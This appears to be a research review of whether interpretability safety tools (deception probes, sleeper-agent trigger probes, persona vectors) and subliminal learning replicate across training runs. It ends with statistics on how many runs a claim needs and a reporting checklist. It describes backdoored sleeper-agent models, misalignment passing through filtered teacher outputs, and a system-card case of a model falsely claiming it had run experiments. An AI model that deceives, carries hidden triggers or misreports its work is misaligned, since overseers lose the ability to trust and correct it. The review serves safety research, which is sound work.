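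A deception probe's performance depends heavily on how researchers build it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Training data and layer mattered much less. Choosing the best single probe raised the average score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. If two laboratories disagree about deception probes, the cause is therefore more likely to be their prompts than their training seeds, though no one seems to have published a test of deception probes across pretraining runs.

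The evidence for hidden-trigger probes is thinner. A "sleeper agent" is a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), as recounted in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), found that a simple linear probe could detect when such a model was about to misbehave, even though they fitted the probe without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) built a new version of the probe as a baseline for other models with hidden triggers, again using general examples of aligned and misaligned behaviour. Because the probe was rebuilt, this tests whether the method works on new models but doesn't test the original probe on them.

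Researchers do not seem to have published a test in which they insert the same trigger several times with different seeds, or into several pretraining runs, and compare the resulting probes. Repeating only the fine-tuning, on one base model, would take fairly little compute. It would show whether a probe fitted to one sleeper agent can detect another made from the same base model, which is the easiest case for reusing a probe unchanged.

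A persona vector represents a character trait, such as malice. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can compute one automatically from a description of the trait, by subtracting a model's average activations without the trait from its average activations with it. They can add or subtract the vector to change the model's behaviour, or use it to monitor the model. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and computed separate vectors for a Qwen model and a Llama model. Later researchers extended it to the "Big Five" personality traits, with a vector for each end of each trait.

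These studies extend the method to new models and traits, but nobody seems to have tested persona vectors across pretraining runs. The closest evidence comes from the refusal direction and from McCann's steering vectors, which are computed in much the same way as persona vectors and failed to transfer unchanged. Persona vectors and linear probes will probably fail to transfer too unless they are rotated first.

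### Subliminal learning

The findings above concern particular directions and heads. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of evidence that models can share an internal code. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on data unrelated to the trait.

In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded outputs in the wrong format and fine-tuned a student model, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and over 60% of the time after it. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference, or with a different favourite, showed no such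 increase.

Misalignment can also spread from a teacher model to students trained on its output. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from its output. Its students gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. These rates are averages over five fine-tuning runs.

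Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about a teacher and student that start with identical weights. Suppose the teacher acquires a trait through a small change d in its weights. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the unrelated training data respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its step is proportional to JᵀJd, and

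(student's step) · d ∝ ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. In the first case, a small enough step brings the student closer to having the trait.

A model with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the trait is a high output for the input (1, 1). The teacher starts with weights (1, 1), and training it to have the trait changes them to (1.1, 1.1), which raises that output from 2 to 2.2. A student is then trained to copy the teacher only on the input (1, 0), where the teacher's output is 1.1.

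| Student's starting weights | Weights after copying | Output for (1, 1), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), same as the teacher | (1.1, 1) | 2, then 2.1 |
| (3, −1) | (1.1, −1) | 2, then 0.1 |

The two students start with the same output for (1, 1), and neither sees that input in training. The first acquires half of the teacher's change. The second moves far away from it, and almost all of this movement would have happened even if the teacher had never learned the trait. Cloud and colleagues derive the more general result that the trait has almost no influence on the student's first step when the starting weights differ.

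The theorem covers one small training step on the teacher's full outputs, but the experiments used many steps on filtered samples, so controls with different models are important. Cloud and colleagues paired four GPT models with one another, using only animals for which each model could pass the preference to a copy of itself. Preferences transferred reliably between different models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share an initialization. Another test found no reliable transfer between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B. If the numbers contained an ordinary reference to owls, we would expect other models to learn from it too.

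Cloud and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a small image classifier. They gave a teacher 50 extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained it to recognise digits. They then trained a student to copy only the extra outputs on images of random noise. The student became good at recognising digits if it had the teacher's starting weights, but not if it had different ones. A student with different weights recovered some of the effect if it was first trained to imitate the untrained teacher, so similar starting behaviour can partly substitute for identical starting weights.

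In their original summary, *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues wrote that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that this is too strong. They trained many students on number lists, using models that shared some parts of their history but not others. For Pythia-160M, they got the following results:

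| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Preferences can pass between models from separate pretraining runs, but the effect is usually far weaker. In OLMo models, the median increase in the probability of naming the target animal was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model, and 2.1 to 3.4 points when they were different models. These medians leave out students that didn't beat the controls, so the typical gain between different models is even smaller. OLMo models that shared only their starting weights showed no larger gain than those that shared only their pretraining data.

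To make this comparison, Tang and colleagues had to correct an error in the PolyPythias models. Some of the released models were supposed to differ only in their starting weights, but their weight seeds were the same. Tang and colleagues retrained two models with new starting weights. Anyone who used the released versions to study the effect of starting weights would have overestimated how much models with different starting weights have in common.

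Part of the signal comes from how often the teacher uses each number, rather than from the order of the numbers. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched only these frequencies. In Pythia, the lists retained 40% to 92% of the effect between copies of the same model, but in OLMo only 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano.

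Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences then transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. But the training data included the teacher's probabilities for animal names, so it was related to the preferences. In a version of this training that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names eliminated almost all transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model, although other words related to the animal may have contributed.

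*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. But Tang and colleagues found the effect in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights, so LoRA isn't necessary, though it may affect how strong the effect is.

Subliminal learning is direct evidence that part of what a model learns from another model's output depends on the two models' shared lineage. The dependence isn't absolute, and it doesn't identify which features or circuits they share. A developer could carefully filter a misaligned model's output and still pass on the misalignment by training a related model on it. Cloud and colleagues therefore argue that safety evaluations should consider where a model and its training data came from, as well as how the model behaves.

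### What researchers have repeated

| Finding | Across pretraining runs? | Other repetitions | Does the same direction or probe transfer unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | Yes, with refitting | Fine-tuning runs of one base model; different families, with refitting | Yes between fine-tuning runs of one base model; between pretraining runs, only after a rotation |
| Deception probes | No test found | The analysis, with 2,000 probes; different families and sizes, with refitting | No test found across runs |
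| Hidden-trigger probes | No test found | Other models with hidden triggers, with refitting | No test found across runs |
| Persona vectors | No test found | Different families and traits, with refitting | No test found, but similar steering vectors failed between pretraining runs |
| Emergent misalignment: behaviour | No test found | Fine-tuning seeds, datasets and families | Does not apply |
| Emergent misalignment: direction and heads | No test found | Fine-tuning runs of one base model on different datasets | Often between similar datasets; the direction failed between insecure code and medical advice |
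| Subliminal learning | Yes | Fine-tuning runs; different families | Does not apply; traits pass most strongly through number lists when teacher and student are the same model |

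## When does a safety claim need several training runs, and how many?

Nobody seems to have tested a deception probe across pretraining runs, but a company that uses one to monitor a single model may not need such a test, depending on what it wants to claim. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the training data and the scheme for choosing starting weights. A finding about the artifact may not hold for the procedure. Interpretability researchers also make claims about their own methods, which need a third kind of evidence.

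### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This deployed model contains the mechanism | "This chatbot has an internal signal that it is lying" | Tests on the same weights, with new inputs and interventions |
| Models trained this way contain it | "Our safety training produces such a signal" | Several independent training runs |
| This method finds such mechanisms reliably | "Our procedure detects hidden triggers" | Many models in which researchers already know the answer |

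A company that fits a probe to its chatbot to catch deceptive answers needs to know how often the probe misses deception and raises false alarms on that chatbot, including on inputs unlike those used to fit the probe. Training more copies of the chatbot wouldn't help it measure this. The probe could even rely on a quirk that no other run would develop and still work, as long as the weights stayed the same. If the company trains the chatbot further, it has to validate the probe again.

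A developer that says its training recipe produces a detectable signal is predicting something about models that don't exist yet. Testing one trained model gives a sample of one for that claim, no matter how many prompts the developer uses.

To test a method for detecting a mechanism, researchers need some models without that mechanism, because a method that reports a hidden trigger in every model is useless. They can create a test set by inserting triggers into some models and not others. A method can be reliable even if the models don't share components, as Chang and colleagues showed with refitted refusal directions.

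### The case for routine replication

Bali and colleagues want researchers to check circuits across training runs before relying on them in areas such as medicine, finance and nuclear power, where one failure could do serious harm. In their example, researchers train a model on data about a disease and find a circuit that influences its diagnoses. The circuit may be spurious, so they can't treat it as an account of the disease until it has reappeared in retrained copies. Even a circuit that reappears might reflect a flaw in the data, as Chang and colleagues' "harm direction" did.

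Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers should explain why training produces a mechanism, since such an explanation would apply to any model trained by the same process. They complain that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. If a study reports that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects, but another run uses different neurons, the study has described an implementation detail.

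They also point out that averaging over seeds is a theoretical choice, because it treats whatever is specific to one run as noise. That is reasonable for a claim about a training recipe, but someone monitoring one deployed model may need those run-specific details.

One of their examples is neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class of object. These neurons looked like a promising way to interpret the networks until researchers found that the neurons harmed performance. Later work explained them as a leftover from early training. This example is a good argument for studying checkpoints, which a single run can supply, but a weaker one for repeating the whole run.

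### Objections to replication

The most obvious objection to requiring several runs is cost. Each of Sellam and colleagues' 25 BERT models took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's AI chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, and BERT is tiny by current standards. No company is likely to train a frontier model 25 times for an interpretability study. Trott replies that a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate, which is true but doesn't make the extra runs affordable. A more practical reply is that developers should claim only what they can afford to test. A developer with one run can still make well-supported claims about that model, and it needs evidence about the training recipe only if it wants to rely on the finding in future models.

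Another objection is that a single case can prove that an effect exists. In *Would you agree if N is three?*, Psarou, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2025) point out that in monkey experiments, one animal with an effect refutes the hypothesis that no animal has it. Similarly, one model that learned to deceive its testers would refute the claim that its training recipe never produces deceptive models. One training run can therefore justify a warning if the evidence from it is strong, but reassurance takes more than one, because one honest model doesn't show that the recipe always produces honest ones.

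Replications in small models may also fail to carry over to large ones, since even within the Pythia suite the largest models trained less consistently. Trott replies that a general claim should at least hold across seeds of one small model. Passing that test is only weak evidence about frontier models. Failing it is a reason to doubt the claim, but not a decisive one, because larger models might resemble one another more. When Trott compared how previous-token attention developed in different Pythia models, the curves matched better for larger models.

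Automated tools might make general claims unnecessary. If a program can find the relevant circuit in any new model within hours, a company could rerun it after every retraining. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of how the models differ. For safety, the bigger issue is that the company would depend on the program working in models it has never been tested on, so someone would still have to check that its success rate replicates across training runs.

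### How many runs?

Suppose a mechanism appears in a fraction f of all the runs that a training recipe could produce. The chance that n independent runs all contain it is fⁿ. If f were 0.37, three out of three runs would contain it only about 5% of the time, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. So a researcher who finds it in three out of three runs can say with 95% confidence that it appears in at least 37% of runs. When all n runs contain the mechanism, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/n).

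This assumes the test for the mechanism never gives a false positive. Psarou and colleagues allow for a 5% false-positive rate by subtracting 0.05 from the bound and dividing the result by 0.95.

| Runs, all with the mechanism | Lower bound on its frequency | Lower bound with 5% false positives | Chance that n runs miss a variant found in 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 80% |
| 3 | 37% | 34% | 51% |
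| 5 | 55% | 53% | 33% |
| 10 | 74% | 73% | 11% |
| 50 | 94% | 94% | Under 0.01% |

Psarou and colleagues recommend using one animal for a claim about that animal, or at least five for a claim about the population. They choose five because they consider 50% the lowest useful frequency, and five is the smallest sample in which finding a result in every animal puts the one-sided lower bound above 50%. With a two-sided 95% interval, the lower limit for five out of five is 45%, and it takes six animals to pass 50%.

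Showing that a mechanism appears in more than half of runs is a low standard for many safety claims. A developer that plans to rely on the mechanism being present in its next model may want 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs contain it. That takes 59 runs that all contain the mechanism, or 299 if the target is 99% of runs. The same numbers apply to showing that a dangerous variant is rare, except that every run must lack the variant. Fourteen runs give a 95% chance of seeing a variant that occurs in one run out of five, but a variant that occurs in one out of 100 would probably not appear even in 50 runs.

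One exception lowers the bounds a lot. With the same allowance for false positives, finding the mechanism in four of five models gives a lower bound of 31%, and finding it in nine of ten gives 59%. Some exceptions may be failures of the test. If a method detects the mechanism in only 90% of the models that have it, the chance that it detects the mechanism in all five of five such models is 59% (0.9⁵). Psarou and colleagues have to assume perfect detection because they can't know how often they miss an effect in a monkey. AI researchers can estimate this by inserting mechanisms into models and checking how often their method finds them.

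Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, recommend estimating how common an effect is as well as its average size, and say their approach also works for deep neural networks. In one of their simulations, 10 of 20 people had an effect. The average across all 20 was not significantly different from zero, but testing each person separately suggested that 25% to 70% of people have the effect. Zhao and colleagues' training runs had a similar split that was not visible in the averages.

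All these calculations treat the runs as a random sample from one training recipe. Fifty seeds of Pythia provide little evidence about how often a mechanism appears in another company's models, which differ in data and design. Trott adds that the models available to researchers aren't a representative sample of possible models, since companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes.

### Twelve models can count as three

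The bounds also assume that the runs are independent. Chang and colleagues found a working refusal direction in all 12 of their models, which would give a lower bound of 78% if the models were independent. But the models came from three pretraining runs with four fine-tuning runs each. Models built on the same base inherit its features and will usually agree, so for a claim about what pretraining produces, the sample size is three and the lower bound is 37%.

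For averages, there is a standard formula for the number of independent runs that m related runs are worth:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here, ρ is the correlation between runs that share a base model. If ρ is 0.9, ten fine-tuning runs from the same base model are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent runs, and adding more fine-tuning runs hardly increases that number.

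Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting related measurements as independent ones. Lazic criticised neuroscientists for it in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*. Christopher Fiorillo, whose work was among Lazic's examples, replied that researchers who record from many neurons in only two monkeys have made progress because most of what they study varies little between brains. The same defence might work for the timing of previous-token heads, which hardly varies between training runs, but not for refusal directions, which are unrelated in different pretraining runs.

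If a claim is about fine-tuning, the right sample is a set of fine-tuning runs. For example, to learn how often training a particular model on insecure code makes it misaligned, a researcher should repeat the fine-tuning on that model.

Sellam and colleagues show how to handle both kinds of run when measuring the strength of an effect. They measured gender bias in the 25 BERT models by training five classifiers on top of each to identify whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation between the classifier's gender associations for 60 occupations and the real share of men and women in those jobs. Accuracy was similar across the pretraining runs, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher with only one of these models could have reported almost no bias or a strong one.

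To measure uncertainty, they first averaged the results of the five classifiers for each BERT model, so that these wouldn't count as extra pretraining runs. Then, 1,000 times, they drew 25 models at random from the 25, allowing repeats, drew 60 occupations in the same way, and recalculated the average bias.

They used this method to compare two ways of reducing bias with text in which they had swapped the gendered pronouns. Training the existing models a little longer on this text gave an average bias of 0.26, and training 25 new models on it from scratch gave 0.19. The difference looked clear when they allowed only for variation between runs (p = 0.005), but it could easily have been chance when they also allowed for the limited number of occupations in the test (p = 0.13). More training runs would not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing so few occupations.

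### Cheaper substitutes

Suites of small models let many studies use the same training runs. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Rivière and Trott studied attention heads that help distinguish word senses. They used the available seeds of Pythia-14M to check their results, then repeated the full analysis on one Pythia-410M model. The ability developed along a very similar path in every seed, but the layer containing the key heads varied. Reusing small models is an inexpensive way to find such variation, but testing a single larger model can't show whether the layer varies at that size too.

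Studies that use the same suite share its training runs, so ten studies of PolyPythias don't add up to 100 independent runs per size. A mistake in the suite, such as the repeated weight seeds that Tang and colleagues found, affects every study that uses it. A suite may also fail to represent the model it imitates. The original BERT scored higher than all 25 of Sellam and colleagues' models on one test and lower on another, which they suggest may be due to both chance and differences in training.

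Branching means continuing training from a saved checkpoint under new conditions. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 models for an extra 50,000 steps each on text with swapped pronouns. A full run took two million steps, so all 25 branches together required fewer steps than one new model. Comparing each branch with its own original made the reduction in bias easy to detect. Average bias fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). This worked well because the branches came from 25 separate pretraining runs, whereas branches from one checkpoint share everything the model had learned by then.

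A researcher could reduce that overlap by branching earlier, but this would save less compute. Previous-token heads in Pythia form at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Testing whether they would form again means branching before then, so each branch would need over 99% of the compute of a full run. Branching saves more compute for mechanisms that form late.

A large model's partly trained checkpoints can predict what it will do better than smaller, fully trained models can. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work that found this for memorisation, though neither kind of prediction was good enough. But a checkpoint can't show what a second training run would have learned.

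Refitting the tool is the easiest check, but it tests only the tool. *Certified Circuits* (2026) ran its circuit-finding method 40 times with different seeds for each of 100 image classes, and the circuits for a class had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.97. That is excellent repeatability, but a method can return the same circuit every time because its settings never change. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied eight kinds of settings in a circuit search, including the metric, the circuit size and the way of disabling components, using only options from published implementations. On one model and one task, the resulting circuits were more alike than random circuits of the same size, but their functions agreed hardly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.01).

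These checks vary a seed without retraining the model. In "Explanation Multiplicity", the seed chooses the prompts. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), it chooses which random heads to remove as a control. That control gave similar results across nine seeds in OLMo 1B, but in Pythia 1B the result depended mostly on the seed. The paper recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and accepts one seed when the effect is small. I think accepting one seed is risky, because a single control could show a small effect by luck. Removing another set of heads takes far less compute than retraining, so it makes sense to use several seeds every time.

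### What Anthropic's system cards report

In a system card, a developer describes its tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards from June to September 2026 include analyses of the models' internals, and the September card describes the method in some detail.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a tool that translates the model's activations into short English descriptions. An AI investigator used the tool to look for differences between what the model wrote and what it represented internally, mostly in transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged. In one case, the model wrote that a game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model represented the experiment as invented.

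Anthropic concludes that the issues it found match those in earlier models and don't indicate significant misalignment. The section describing the analysis doesn't report a repeat on a retrained model, which isn't a flaw if the claim is only about Mythos 5.1. A bigger concern is that all the activations came from an early snapshot, whereas most evaluations in the card used the final one. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that awareness of being graded, which the September analysis also looked for, increased during training. Repeating the analysis on the final weights would take far fewer resources than retraining and would better support a claim about the released model.

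The comparison with earlier models is some evidence that the findings aren't peculiar to one run. Successive models differ in many ways, so a pattern that persists across them is fairly robust. But the models aren't a random sample from one training recipe, and they may not be independent, because their training data include text generated by other models.

The July card for Claude Opus 5 says that Anthropic generally tests several snapshots for dangerous capabilities and considers the trend. These snapshots all come from one training run. The September card also gives 95% confidence intervals for its behavioural audit, based on about 4,100 investigations per model. The intervals help readers judge whether one released model behaves better than another, but they don't measure how much the score would change if Anthropic trained the same model again.

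### A reporting checklist

A study that makes a safety claim about a model's internals should state:

1. Whether the claim is about one model, a training recipe or a method.
2. Which snapshot the researchers analysed, and whether it is the one in use.
3. How many independent pretraining runs they used, with fine-tuning runs counted separately ("three pretraining runs with four fine-tuning runs each", rather than "12 models").
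4. What each seed controlled: starting weights, data order, prompts, the tool or a random control.
5. Which tools they refitted for each model and which they transferred unchanged.
6. How they decided whether the mechanism was present, and whether they set this rule before looking at the additional runs.
7. The result for every run, including failures.
8. The lower bound on the mechanism's frequency or, for the size of an effect, an interval that covers variation in both the runs and the test examples.
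9. How closely repeated analyses of the same model agree, and how much agreement chance would produce.
10. If there was only one run, that the conclusion covers only that model. Neuroscientists already write such sentences. *Stimulus-specific plasticity of macaque V1 spike rates and gamma*, which used two to four monkeys per dataset, states that this number "only allows an inference on our sample (rather than the population)".
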